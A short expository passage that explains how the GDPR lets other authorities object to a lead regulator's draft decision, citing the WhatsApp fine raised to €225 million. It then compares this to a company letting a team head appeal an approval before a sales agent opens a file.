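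The GDPR partly addresses this by letting the other authorities object to a draft decision and take the dispute to the European Data Protection Board. In December 2020, the Irish authority proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for failing to explain properly how it used people's data. Other national authorities objected, the Board required a reassessment, and the final fine, announced in September 2021, was €225 million. The sales agent's company could do something similar by letting the head of Dana's team appeal against an approval before the agent opens the file. The appeal would go to someone whom neither she nor the manager had chosen.
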